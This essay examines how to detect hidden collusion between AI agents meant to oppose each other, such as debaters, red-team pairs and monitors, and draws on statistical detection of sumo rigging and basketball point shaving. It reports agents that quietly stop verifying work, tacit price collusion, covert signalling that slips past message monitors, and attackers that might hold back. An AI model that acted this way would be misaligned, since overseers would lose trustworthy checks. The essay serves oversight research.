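# Detecting hidden collusion between AI agents meant to compete

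## What it means for opposed AI agents to collude

Opposed AI agents collude when their assigned roles require them to oppose or check each other, but they cooperate against the aim of whoever set them up. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with some independence, such as writing code, running tools, sending messages or judging other work. People can no longer read everything these agents produce, and on hard problems they could not always judge it if they did. One response is to have other AI systems do part of the checking and give them a reason to find fault. This stops working if the two sides secretly stop opposing each other. Research on hidden collusion studies whether an outsider could detect this. Some of its methods come from the study of sport, where economists found rigged sumo bouts using little more than the records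 of who beat whom.

### Setting AI against AI

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents argue before a human judge. Both agents receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to know any of this beforehand, because one side's win is the other's loss and each agent therefore has a reason to point out problems with the other's case. The scheme rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which helps only if the opponent wants to refute it. Irving and colleagues considered the possibility that a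 strong enough agent might hack the debate software so that both sides win forever. Their remedy was to let the opponent win by exposing the attempt, which also works only if the agents are really opposed. Debate is still a leading proposal for supervising very capable systems, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds a new protocol for it. Evidence on how much debate helps judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges benefited from debates, while weaker language models acting as judges mostly did not.

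In red-team versus blue-team training, an attacker and a defender learn by competing against each other. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI has done this on a very large scale. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, e-mail or file to get a model that reads them to obey. The attacker is rewarded when a valid attack works, and the defender when it resists and still finishes its original task. During training, the attacker's success rate dips whenever the defender learns to block a trick, then recovers as the attacker finds another. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time, and in a later exercise the attacker succeeded against that model in under 4% of attempts. This low rate is reassuring only if the attacker was trying. Wallace and colleagues did see it keep inventing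 new attacks, but an attacker that held back would produce the same rate and leave the weakness in place. A single model can also play both attacker and defender, as in Self-RedTeam, an earlier system described in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026).

When one AI system monitors another, the monitor reads the other's work and approves or flags it. Monitors are already in routine use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The two systems are opposed only because the monitor's job is to report what the other agent got wrong or concealed; they are not scored against each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that every scheme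 of this sort assumes that the monitor and the agent it checks fail in different ways, and that hardly anyone tests this assumption.

### A reviewer who waves work through

Suppose an office worker reviews a colleague's report and approves it with a wrong figure in it. The reviewer may have been doing the colleague a favour, but may also have been tired, or have learned the job from the same faulty manual as the colleague. If reviewers in this office miss about 30% of errors, an outsider can learn almost nothing from one missed error about why it was missed.

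Now suppose someone plants 20 errors of ordinary difficulty in the colleague's reports, and the reviewer misses 12. At a 30% miss rate, six would be typical, and 12 or more would happen about once in 200 such trials. Something is probably different about this pair, but the count doesn't show what. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the colleague's reports always arriving late on a Friday. Innocent explanations become less likely if the same reviewer catches planted errors at the usual rate in everyone else's reports, and other reviewers catch them at the usual rate in this colleague's.

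### What counts as collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the usual meaning of collusion, in which several actors break the rules together to gain an advantage that harms others. It is unclear what "gain" and "together" mean for software. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) compares several answers. Foxabbott and colleagues had split the usual meaning into secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit that harms a victim, then dropped the first two because the harm is the same without them. Rose and colleagues also drop mutual benefit, because language models may have no coherent preferences to measure it by. They ask instead whether the agents communicated, which can include watching what the others did, and then took actions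 the operator considers harmful. A forum post, *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, gives the simplest definition, that an agent fails to keep to its assigned role as a result of interacting with other agents.

The definition at the start of this section is close to that one. It is based on the agents' roles and what the operator wanted, and it leaves out intent. That seems right, because an operator whose monitor has stopped monitoring has the same problem whether or not the monitor meant to stop. Considering roles also helps with what Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem, the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Two agents that pool their notes on a joint project are doing their job, while a debater that feeds its opponent winning arguments is failing at the role it was given.

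Collusion may be agreed or tacit. In agreed collusion, one agent proposes the arrangement and another accepts, openly or through hidden signals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists ways to hide a signal, including word choice, choice of topic, and the size or timing of a bid. It also warns against training agents to avoid whatever a message monitor catches, since that pushes them towards channels the monitor cannot check.

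Tacit collusion arises without any message or agreement to collude, for example because each agent learns from repeated rewards that it earns less by competing hard. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models acting as sellers settled on prices 22% above the competitive benchmark when both gave weight to future profits, while two short-sighted sellers did not collude.

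*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a case much like the office reviewer. In each of ten episodes, two agents complete a task and then judge each other's work. They may accept it only after reading the other's complete work log, but the logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rules require them to reject it. Afterwards each agent learns whether its verdict matched the truth. The work is correct in 87% of episodes, so an agent that follows the rule is told it was wrong 87% of the time. Within a few episodes, the agents write notes to themselves that loosen the rule, and then they start accepting. Neither has to propose anything to the other. In the model that Luo and colleagues went on to retrain, both agents accepted without the evidence in 65% of episodes.

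Most of the work they accepted was correct, so an auditor who checked only whether approvals were right would find a respectable record. The auditor would have to count the approvals they gave without a log to see that they had stopped checking.

Incompetence is fairly easy to distinguish from collusion given enough data. A weak debater loses to every opponent and a careless monitor misses errors by every agent it checks, whereas collusion tends to occur with a particular partner or when the stakes are high.

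Shared mistakes are a harder problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to err together, the more so if they are accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. A monitor that approves a false statement because it makes the same mistake as the author has colluded with nobody. Gorbett and colleagues call the result false agreement, and give its rate as

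FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' chances of accepting a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Put in error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors were independent, both models would accept about 5 false claims in every 1,000. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one kind of readout, the number is about 29. A tester who had assumed independence would see nearly six times the expected number of joint approvals and might well announce a conspiracy. Mixing model families does not rescue the assumption, since the cross-family correlation of 0.26 still gives about 22. Nor does adding judges, if they all see the same material. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) says of three judges reading one document that they "are one monitor counted three times".

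Many joint errors are poor evidence of collusion by themselves. A fairer test would first have the two models judge the same claims without contact, then measure whether they err together more often once they interact.

### The logic of a test

Any statistical test for collusion needs a baseline and a signature. The baseline is the set of results to expect if every contestant played honestly. The signature is a pattern in results or behaviour that is more likely under collusion than under honest play.

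Suppose two equally strong debaters meet 20 times, and the tester has named in advance the one that collusion might favor. If both debate honestly, each contest is a coin toss, so all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) sequences of wins and losses are equally likely. The named debater wins 16 or more contests in 6,196 of these sequences, or about 0.6%. A rule that flags every such record therefore flags about 0.6% of honest cases, which is its false-alarm rate.

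For a pair chosen beforehand, 16 wins would be quite strong evidence of collusion. But the same rule applied to 300 honest pairs would flag one or two of them on average, with an 83% chance of flagging at least one. An analyst who searches several hundred pairs and presents the most lopsided one has not shown collusion unless the calculation accounts for the number of pairs searched.

The rule can also miss real collusion. Its power is the share of collusive cases that it flags (machine-learning papers call this recall). If thrown contests raise the favoured debater's chance of winning to 80%, that debater wins 16 or more contests 63% of the time. If they raise it only to 60%, the power drops to about 5%. A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but misses more collusion. Requiring 18 wins cuts false alarms to about 0.02%, but the rule then catches only a fifth of the pairs that collude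 at the 80% level.

How far to trust a flag depends on how common collusion is. If three of those 300 pairs collude at the 80% level, the 16-win rule will on average flag about two colluding pairs and about two honest ones. A flag is therefore enough reason to read a pair's transcripts, but it falls far short of proof that they colluded. The people reading the transcripts can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some automated flags as false positives when the flagged training environments really were flawed.

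Many detectors return a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure of their quality is the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random collusive case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead anyone who has to run one. Rose and colleagues cite follow-up work in which detectors still ranked cases well after the colluding agents learned of the monitoring, but recall at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

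### Results, messages and internal states

A detector can use the agents' results, their messages or their internal activity. Results include who won, which work passed review and what price a seller charged. Messages include everything the agents send each other and, where the operator keeps them, their private notes. *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing framework for cooperative agents, uses both results and messages. It measures how far the group's results fall short of the best joint outcome, and it has a judge rate the agents' shared message board for collusion from 0 to 5. A 2 means mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation", so the boundary between collusion and cooperation is unclear here too.

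An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, instead of its text. Probes matter because colluding agents may write nothing incriminating. In one environment that Rose and colleagues examined, agents stated their coordination in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. On a card game with covert signalling, the researchers' best probe-based method for each of four models reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, while a monitor that read transcripts without examples of the signals failed. However, the agents in that game were instructed to collude, and probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partly to agents that colluded without being told to. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which an outside tester often lacks.

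The methods from sport detect collusion from results, so they don't require a confession or access to anyone's private thoughts. This makes them suitable for collusion that nobody ever put into words. Agents can keep quiet about a fix, but they gain nothing from it unless it changes a result. That change may still be missed if it is small or affects a result that nobody recorded.

To detect collusion between models, we need to know which signatures distinguish a fixed contest from an honest one when the contestants share blind spots, and how many contests it takes to tell such a signature from luck. We also need to know how much of the signature remains when the colluders know the test. A language model may have read the sumo paper in training, whereas the wrestlers competed before any such analysis had been published.

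## How match-rigging was found in sumo records

In 2002 the economists Duggan and Levitt, in *Winning Isn't Everything*, presented what they called overwhelming evidence that elite sumo wrestlers threw bouts for one another. Japanese police came across written proof more than eight years later. Much of the paper deals with the innocent explanation that a wrestler who badly needs a win may simply fight harder. Anyone who looks for collusion in results will have to consider similar innocent explanations.

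### Why the eighth win is worth buying

Sumo has six major tournaments a year, each lasting 15 days. The 66 or so elite wrestlers each fight once a day. Duggan and Levitt's data cover almost every bout at this level from January 1989 to January 2000, about 32,000 bouts among 281 wrestlers. The data include each bout's wrestlers, winner and day, and in nearly all cases each wrestler's stable, the household where he lives and trains under a master. Wrestlers from the same stable do not fight each other.

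A wrestler's rank, which changes after every tournament, determines his salary. He is guaranteed to rise if he wins eight or more bouts and falls if he wins fewer. Duggan and Levitt plotted the average change in rank against the number of wins and got a nearly straight line with one jump, at the eighth win. That win raises a wrestler about 11 places, compared with about three for an ordinary extra win. They valued one place at roughly $3,000 a year, which makes the eighth win worth about $33,000 and an ordinary one about $9,000. The stakes are even higher near the bottom of the elite. The fortieth-ranked wrestler earned about $170,000 a year and the seventieth, just outside the elite, about $15,000.

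On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses may face one with eight wins and six losses. The bout is worth about 11 places in the rankings to the first wrestler and about three to the second. If the second loses on purpose, the two together finish about eight places higher than if he had won, so the first can afford to pay him for it.

If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of them would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. In fact 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. The two groups together make up 38.2%, close to the 39.3% that coin tosses predict, so it looks as if a good many sevens had turned into eights. There is a smaller imbalance one step further out, where 16.2% finished with nine wins and 13.9% with six. Duggan and Levitt expected this too, because a wrestler who buys a win on day 13 may go on to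 win honestly and end up with one more than he needed. (The paper says that the histogram covers 60,000 tournament records. But 67 tournaments of about 66 wrestlers give only some 4,400, so the figure probably counts bouts.)

Real wrestlers differ in ability, but this would shrink both middle groups about equally. It would not explain why wrestlers cluster on one side of the line.

### From excess wins to fixed bouts

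The histogram leaves open who beat whom. Perhaps wrestlers on seven wins tend to draw weak opponents on the last day. To deal with this, Duggan and Levitt estimated how much being on the margin added to a wrestler's chance of winning a given bout:

Win = β × Margin + γ × (difference in rank) + wrestler effect + opponent effect + error

Win is 1 for a victory and 0 for a defeat. Margin is 1 if only the wrestler is on the margin, −1 if only his opponent is, and 0 if both or neither are. A wrestler is on the margin on day 15 if he has exactly seven wins, on day 14 if he has six or seven, on day 13 if he has five, six or seven, and so on. The wrestler and opponent effects, which statisticians call fixed effects, give each man his own baseline, so that a strong wrestler's usual wins aren't attributed to being on the margin. The strictest version gives each pair of wrestlers its own baseline. If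 A normally beats B 60% of the time, but 85% of the time when only A is on the margin, the excess for that pair is 25 percentage points.

With fixed effects for wrestlers and opponents, the excess was 24.9 percentage points on day 15, 15.2 on day 14, 11.0 on day 13, 6.4 on day 12 and 1.5 on day 11. (Without fixed effects, the day-12 excess is 3.8, and Duggan and Levitt give it as about 5.) Each figure has a standard error of just under two points, which is how far chance alone tends to move it. A result within about two standard errors of zero could easily be luck, so the excess is clear on the last four days but not on day 11. The day-15 figure stayed between 24.4 and 26.4 across six versions of the regression, so weak opponents are a poor explanation.

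Turning 25 points into a number of fixed bouts takes one more step. Suppose that a share *f* of the bouts is fixed and that the man on the margin always wins those. The others are honest, and he wins half of them. His overall win rate is then

*f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × ½ = ½ + *f*/2

The share of fixed bouts is twice the win rate's excess over one half, so an excess of 25 percentage points means that half the bouts were fixed. Duggan and Levitt use the same calculation to estimate that about 28% of bouts were fixed on day 14, 22% on day 13 and 10% on day 12.

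All of this assumes that rigging accounts for the whole excess. If wanting the win raises an honest wrestler's chances from 50% to 55%, the share of fixed bouts on day 15 falls to about 44%. If it raises them to 65%, the share falls to 29%, and at 75% the excess could arise without any fixed bouts. The size of the excess alone doesn't show which of these figures is right.

### Effort or rigging

Duggan and Levitt concede that high win rates on the margin are "far from conclusive proof", so they looked for patterns that effort would not explain. The most informative was the result of the next match between the same two wrestlers.

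A wrestler whose opponent throws a bout can return the favor by throwing a later one. Most had the chance, since 74% of pairs who met with one man on the margin met again within a year. Duggan and Levitt followed wrestlers who had won on the margin in the last three days of a tournament. In their two previous meetings with the same opponent, these men had done 2.0 points better than their baseline. In the next meeting they were 8.2 points below it, a drop of about ten points, and in the one after that they were 3.1 points above it again. Wrestlers who had lost on the margin showed no similar drop and recovery. They were 4.1 points below their baseline beforehand, 5.6 below at the next meeting and 6.1 below at the one after.

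Extra effort on one day doesn't explain why a wrestler would lose to the same opponent months later, or why only the winners do. Revenge by the beaten wrestler is also an unlikely explanation. Duggan and Levitt found no general tendency for results between two wrestlers to alternate, and the winner did no worse in the next match if both men had been on the margin and so both had needed the win.

The dip was ten points and the excess about 15, so wrestlers returned roughly two-thirds of the wins they gained on the margin. Duggan and Levitt thought this was too little to be all that the losers received, and they suspected cash, though they had no evidence of it. The returned win usually came in an ordinary match. In their manuscript, Duggan and Levitt counted 4,572 pairs who met on the margin at least once in the last three days of a tournament, and more than three-quarters of such meetings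 were between men who met that way only once.

A second regression estimates when wrestlers on the margin do especially well or badly. Wrestlers count as on the margin only in the last three days. In the simplest version of the regression, they won 12.6 percentage points more often than expected. The table shows how much each circumstance changed that excess.

| Circumstance | Change in excess win rate (points) | Standard error |
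|---|---|---|
| Tournament under media scrutiny | −18.8 | 7.1 |
| Opponent in the running for a prize | −14.9 | 4.7 |
| Each extra meeting of the pair in the past year | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrestler in the last year of his career | −3.6 | 4.0 |
| Each year of experience | +0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each extra 10 points of success in other margin bouts between the two stables | +2.7 | 0.6 |

The excess on the margin disappeared in three tournaments held when sumo was under scrutiny for rigging: May 1996, November 1999 and January 2000. In the spring of 1996, a stablemaster and another former wrestler publicly alleged rigging. Both died a few weeks later in the same hospital, hours apart, and police found no evidence of foul play. In late 1999 and early 2000, a former wrestler named Keisuke Itai made new allegations. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *JSA repeats denials over alleged sumo bout-rigging*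 (2000), the Japan Sumo Association replied that all 18 active wrestlers Itai named had denied it, and dropped its threat to sue.

An eighth win is worth as much during a scandal as at any other time, so a wrestler who needs it should try just as hard. But an opponent who already has his eight wins might take the last day easily to avoid injury, and stop doing so when journalists are watching. That would produce the same result without any deal. Duggan and Levitt also considered whether opponents were simply being kind, but thought this unlikely because a loss cost them roughly $10,000. Kindness would still make the contest fixed, because the opponent holds back so that the other man gains, whereas holding back to save his own strength would not. Three tournaments out of 67 is also limited evidence, and in the strictest version of the regression the drop falls just short of the usual standard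 of significance.

Wrestlers on the margin had no advantage against opponents in the running for a prize, which could be worth $100,000. This is weaker evidence of rigging than it seems. Those opponents would be unwilling to sell a bout, but they would also be trying as hard as they could, and their effort alone could explain the result.

The theory of repeated games suggests that collusion holds up better between partners who expect to meet often, since each can punish the other for cheating. The sumo data offer little support for this. The effect of frequent meetings is close to zero and runs opposite to the prediction. Wrestlers near retirement, whom nobody can punish for long, do slightly worse on the margin, as the theory predicts, but the difference could be due to chance. A five-year veteran wins on the margin about four percentage points more often than a newcomer. Duggan and Levitt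 take this to mean that wrestlers build a reputation as reliable partners, but it might also mean that veterans cope better with pressure.

The result for pairs of stables is harder to explain without collusion. For each pair, Duggan and Levitt pooled the results of all bouts in which one man was on the margin, leaving out the bout they were trying to predict. If men on the margin from each stable did well against the other, the man on the margin in the omitted bout also tended to win. If effort were the cause, a stable whose men fight unusually hard under pressure would win its own margin bouts, but it should also be good at resisting a desperate opponent, and the two effects would tend to cancel. An agreement between the stables would raise both stables' win rates on the margin.

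Finally, Duggan and Levitt compared the results with what insiders had claimed. Two former wrestlers, including Itai, had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two men called corrupt met, the one on the margin won 26.0 percentage points more often than he otherwise would. When neither man had been named, the excess was 18.1 points. In the five combinations with at least one wrestler named as clean, it ranged from −3.3 to 4.1 points, and none of these figures differs reliably from zero.

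The clean wrestlers presumably wanted their eighth win as much as anyone, so if effort raised win rates by 25 percentage points, it should have done so for them too, and it didn't. Effort may still have a smaller effect. Against opponents whom nobody had named, clean wrestlers on the margin won 4.1 percentage points more often than usual, with a standard error of 3.1, so the data are consistent with an effect of as much as ten points. The insiders may also have judged partly by watching results, in which case their lists and the statistics are not wholly independent.

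### Checks on later tournaments

*Corruption in Professional Sumo* (Dietl, Lang and Werner, 2010) extended the analysis to 2006. According to the sports historian Wray Vamplew's summary in *Playing Pasts*, from January 1995 to January 2000 wrestlers on the margin won 13% more often than expected and were 10% less likely than predicted to win the next meeting. Both patterns virtually disappeared between March 2000 and May 2003. They returned between then and November 2006, at 9% and 13% respectively.

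Dietl and colleagues attribute the gap to a temporary change in the ranking rules that made the eighth win less special. If they are right, the pattern's return along with the incentive is good evidence that wrestlers respond to the reward. That alone doesn't distinguish rigging from effort, since a smaller reward also gives wrestlers less reason to try hard. But effort can't explain why the reversal at the next meeting also disappeared and returned. The gap began just after Itai's allegations, which could also explain its timing.

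Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, doubt that the value of a winning record changed very much, and find the account of Dietl and colleagues unconvincing. They use a far larger dataset of about 390,000 bouts among 3,379 wrestlers, including trainees, from November 1988 to July 2012. They reproduced the original result for all elite wrestlers almost exactly, at 25.0 percentage points on day 15. They then left out the four highest ranks, because wrestlers at those ranks are expected to win ten or more bouts in a tournament and the eighth win means less to them. The table gives the excess win rate on the margin in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

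| Day | Duggan and Levitt, all elite, 1989–2000 | Hori and Iwamoto, without top ranks, 1989–2000 | Same, 2000 to January 2011 | Same, May 2011 to July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 24.9 (1.8) | 27.2 (2.3) | 10.9 (2.5) | 6.8 (7.4) |
| 14 | 15.2 (1.6) | 16.9 (1.8) | 6.8 (1.9) | −0.7 (5.8) |
| 13 | 11.0 (1.6) | 14.5 (1.9) | 6.6 (1.9) | 3.4 (5.2) |
| 12 | 6.4 (1.7) | 10.7 (2.2) | 3.8 (2.1) | 7.3 (5.6) |
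| 11 | 1.5 (1.8) | 5.7 (2.9) | 4.6 (2.4) | −0.1 (6.7) |

After January 2000, the excess on the last three days fell by more than half but was still clear. In the earlier period, a man who had won on the margin did 14.5 points worse if he met the same opponent in the next tournament, while a man who had lost did only 1.0 point worse. From 2000 to 2011 the two figures were 3.0 and 3.2 points, both within the range of chance, so the reversal, which had been the best evidence against the effort explanation, was no longer detectable. Without other information, a cautious analyst might have concluded that effort explained the remaining excess.

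Trainees fight seven bouts in a tournament, and the fourth win brings a jump in rank much as the eighth does for the elite, so they have a similar reason to try harder in the bout that decides it. But they have little money to buy wins and seldom meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they would find it hard to make deals. Their win totals follow the distribution expected from coin tosses almost perfectly.

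That fact alone is limited evidence, because organisers mostly pair trainees who have identical records. When two men on three wins meet, one of them gets the fourth win and the other does not, however hard they fight. The regression is more useful because it isolates the bouts in which only one man was on the margin. In the last round, the trainee on the margin did 0.3 points worse than expected up to January 2000 and 2.0 points better after it, with standard errors of about four. An effort effect of 25 points would have been clear in these results, but one of about five would not, and an effect of that size would explain much of what remained among the elite after 2000.

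### The text messages

In July 2010, police investigating illegal betting on baseball confiscated mobile phones belonging to a wrestler and a stablemaster. The owners had deleted their messages. The Japan Times' *Texts point to bout fixing sumo floored* (2011) reported the following February that the police had restored the messages and found wrestlers fixing the results of bouts.

Some of the instructions were detailed. The Japan Times' *Bout fixing matches messages* (2011) quotes one wrestler asking another to "Hit hard at the faceoff and please go with the flow". The other agreed, promised to put up a little resistance, and lost the next day. All the bouts discussed in the messages went as planned.

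The messages also showed the cash part of the payment, which Duggan and Levitt could only guess at. One bout seems to have cost as much as 500,000 yen, about $5,000, according to CBS News' *Sumo Tripped Up By Bout-fixing Scandal*, and wrestlers wrote about "owing each other wins". So wrestlers were still trading wins in years when Hori and Iwamoto could barely detect it in results.

The three bouts that *Bout fixing matches messages* describes took place on the ninth day of one tournament and the third and fifth days of another. Duggan and Levitt looked for excess wins by wrestlers on the margin only from day 11, and found them only from day 12. Wrestlers may have lost these three bouts to return earlier favours, or someone may have bought the wins well in advance. In either case, an analyst who looked only at the last few days would have missed them. The messages prove that rigging existed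 and that wrestlers traded both cash and wins for it, but they don't show that the bouts behind the statistical pattern were fixed, since Duggan and Levitt's data stop ten years before the messages begin.

In April 2011 the association disciplined 21 wrestlers and two stablemasters. It called on 19 wrestlers to retire, including six from the top division and eight from the second, according to The Japan Times' *Sumo must clean up its act* (2011). The other five came from the lower divisions, where Hori and Iwamoto found no rigging. Some of the five may have fixed bouts while ranked higher. But a few cheats can also go unnoticed because they barely change their group's average.

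Hori and Iwamoto find that rigging fell to a level they could not detect after the scandal, but this is limited evidence of a decline because they had data from only eight tournaments. Over the last three days, the excess was 3.2 points with a standard error of 3.4, compared with 7.7 points in the eleven years before. The new figure is compatible with no rigging and also with no change since 2010. It does rule out a return to the 1990s level of about 18 points. Hori and Iwamoto add that wrestlers may have become better at hiding their deals.

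### Naming individual wrestlers

The association compiled its list of names from an inquiry into messages, without using win rates, so Hori and Iwamoto could use statistics to check whether the same people stood out. They took all bouts outside the top ranks from March 2000 to January 2011 and compared pairs in which both, one or neither of the wrestlers was later punished.

When neither wrestler was among those the association later punished, the one on the margin won 4.5 percentage points more often than expected in the last three days. The excess was 12.2 points when one of the pair was later punished and 20.5 when both were. By the doubling rule above, about 9% of bouts were fixed in the first group and 41% in the last. The order was the same when Hori and Iwamoto used only the last five years or the last two, though the estimates for the last two years are much less precise. On average,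 then, the punished wrestlers had the most suspicious results. This is good support for the method, because differences in effort would not explain why the excess was largest among men whose names later turned up in an investigation of text messages.

The comparison can't show how often the method would flag an innocent wrestler, because that would require a group known to be honest. Police recovered messages from only some wrestlers, so those who colluded with anyone else, or in person, may have escaped punishment. The excess of 4.5 points among unpunished pairs is more than three times its standard error, and Hori and Iwamoto say that these men were not necessarily clean.

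Duggan and Levitt go further and infer that most of the wrestlers whom the insiders left unnamed were corrupt, since their results were close to those of the men called corrupt. The arithmetic roughly supports this. The excess was 18.1 points for the unnamed wrestlers and 26.0 for those called corrupt. If a fix needs two willing men, and willing pairs fix bouts as often as the men called corrupt, then about five in six of the unnamed wrestlers were willing. But the average doesn't show which ones, and on this estimate, accusing them all would wrongly accuse about one in six.

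Individual records are too short to help much. A wrestler with even chances reaches the last day on seven wins in about one tournament in five, so he has about 12 such bouts in ten years among the elite. If he is honest, he has a 7% chance of winning at least nine of them. If all 281 wrestlers had been honest and fought for that long, about 20 would have had such a record. A man who fixed half of those bouts would reach nine wins only 65% of the time. Records of particular pairs are even shorter, since most pairs who met in such a bout did so only once.

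A single suspicious win doesn't prove that a bout was fixed, either. If Duggan and Levitt's estimate for day 15 is right and half the bouts are fixed, then out of every 100 bouts, the wrestler on the margin wins 50 by arrangement and 25 honestly, and loses 25. One in three of his wins is therefore genuine, and no one can tell which from the results alone.

Even the inquiry, which had messages as evidence, reached disputed findings about individual wrestlers. Tanigawa, a stablemaster, called it "full of holes" in The Japan Times' *Slew of wrestlers forced out of sumo* (2011). The wrestler Sokokurai denied any involvement and refused to retire, and the association fired him. He sued, and in March 2013 the Tokyo District Court ruled the dismissal invalid because it could not find conclusive evidence of misconduct. The association took him back and its president apologised, as Japan Today's *Sumo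 wrestler cleared of match fixing* (2013) reported. Another wrestler, Hoshikaze, brought a similar case and lost. Hori and Iwamoto, writing while some lawsuits were still under way, declined to use their data to judge any individual wrestler.

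## Statistical tests in other contests, and their false alarms

The sumo analysis had two advantages that are rare in other contests. Duggan and Levitt knew where to look because the eighth win is especially valuable, and an honest bout between well-matched wrestlers is close to a coin toss. In most contests, it is harder to say what honest results look like. A few years after the sumo paper, a test that misjudged this made fixed games look common in college basketball.

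### Basketball teams that win by too little

Gamblers on American basketball often bet on the margin of victory. The bookmaker sets a spread, say 14 points, and a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than that. In point shaving, a player on the favoured team takes a bribe to miss a basket or two, so that his team can still win but by less than the spread, and the gamblers who paid him collect on the underdog.

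Wolfers (2006), in *Point Shaving*, tested for it by assuming that honest results fall symmetrically around the spread. If S is the spread, then

P(favourite wins by less than S) = P(favourite wins by between S and 2S)

A team favoured by 14 points should win by 1 to 13 points about as often as it wins by 15 to 27. Point shaving moves games from the upper range to the lower one, and each game moved widens the difference between the two counts by two. In 44,120 games from 1989 to 2005, strong favourites finished in the lower range too often. Wolfers estimated that about 6% of their games involved shaving. *A case study in sports law analytics* puts that at roughly 500 games, or 1% of the total, and reviews the long dispute that followed.

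Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, looked for the same pattern in games that probably nobody had fixed. They began with changes in the spread before a game. Gamblers who have bribed the favourite bet on the underdog, and heavy betting of this kind pushes the spread down. Reutter (2006), in *No foul*, reports that in an early version of the study the spread had risen in 4,350 games, which makes shaving unlikely there, and had fallen or stayed the same in 4,956. The winning margins looked much alike in both groups.

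Careful gamblers might have kept their bets too small to move the spread. Bernhardt and Heston therefore looked at games between lesser teams, for which Las Vegas bookmakers offered no spread. Hardly anyone bet on these games, so there was little reason to fix them. Bernhardt and Heston estimated a spread from ratings of the teams' strength, and the stronger team again won by a little less than the estimate more often than by a little more.

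They suggested two innocent causes. A team that is slightly ahead near the end holds the ball, because fewer shots by either side make an upset less likely. This also keeps the margin small. A team that is far ahead has no need to do this, so very large wins remain common. Fouls can have a similar effect. A strong team whose best players are in foul trouble has good substitutes and still wins narrowly, while a weak team in the same trouble may lose by a lot.

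*Do Basketball Scoring Patterns Reflect Illegal Point Shaving or Optimal In-Game Adjustments?* (Gregory, 2017) predicts what honest games should look like, using a model in which each team decides whether to shoot or wait for a better shot, given the score and the time left. Gregory estimated the teams' abilities from the first halves of 5,258 real games, then simulated the second halves. When the simulated teams tried only to maximise their points, the distribution of margins was nearly symmetric. When they played to win, they stalled if ahead and hurried or fouled if behind, and the distribution became lopsided for strong favourites.

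Gregory then ran Wolfers's test on these simulated games, none of which involved point shaving. The test still indicated shaving in about 7% of games with a spread above 16 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from its result for real games. Real teams also behave much like the simulated ones. In the last five minutes, a favourite takes over two seconds longer per possession for every ten points it is ahead, compared with little more than a tenth of a second in the first half.

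Stevin Smith, the player at the centre of a 1994 scandal at Arizona State, told investigators that he had shaved points mainly by slacking on defence, because poor shooting would have looked more suspicious. If many favourites did this, their opponents should score more than expected. *A case study in sports law analytics* cites work by Borghesi and Dare, who found that the opponents score less than expected.

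Most but not all of the follow-up studies reject Wolfers's conclusion. *Failing to Cover* (Diemer and Leeds, 2013) found that results cluster on both sides of the outcome expected without corruption. The suspicious pattern was also missing from the national tournament, where players care more about winning and more people are watching. According to the review, however, teams playing to win could explain most of this too.

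None of these studies rules out shaving. Bernhardt and Heston compared games whose spreads rose with games whose spreads fell. If about 40% of games fall in each of the two ranges, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by nearly two percentage points. Shaving would have to move about two games in every hundred to stand out from chance.

Point shaving does exist on a smaller scale. In January 2026, federal prosecutors charged 26 people over bribes to players in American college games and in the Chinese league. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, more than 39 players on more than 17 college teams fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games over two seasons. The usual bribe was $10,000 to $30,000 a game. Jalen Smith, one of the fixers, pleaded guilty and received six years in prison (Rybaltowski,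 *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison*, 2026). Another, the gambler Shane Hennen, pleaded guilty in October (Field Level Media, *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes*, 2026).

Wolfers's data contain about 2,750 games a season, so at that rate 29 games in two seasons would be about half of one percent of the total. The test would have missed most of them anyway, because the fixers generally bribed players on underdogs and sometimes bet only on the first half. An underdog that loses by too much even moves a game into the upper range, which helps hide any shaving by favourites.

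### Chess players who draw too often

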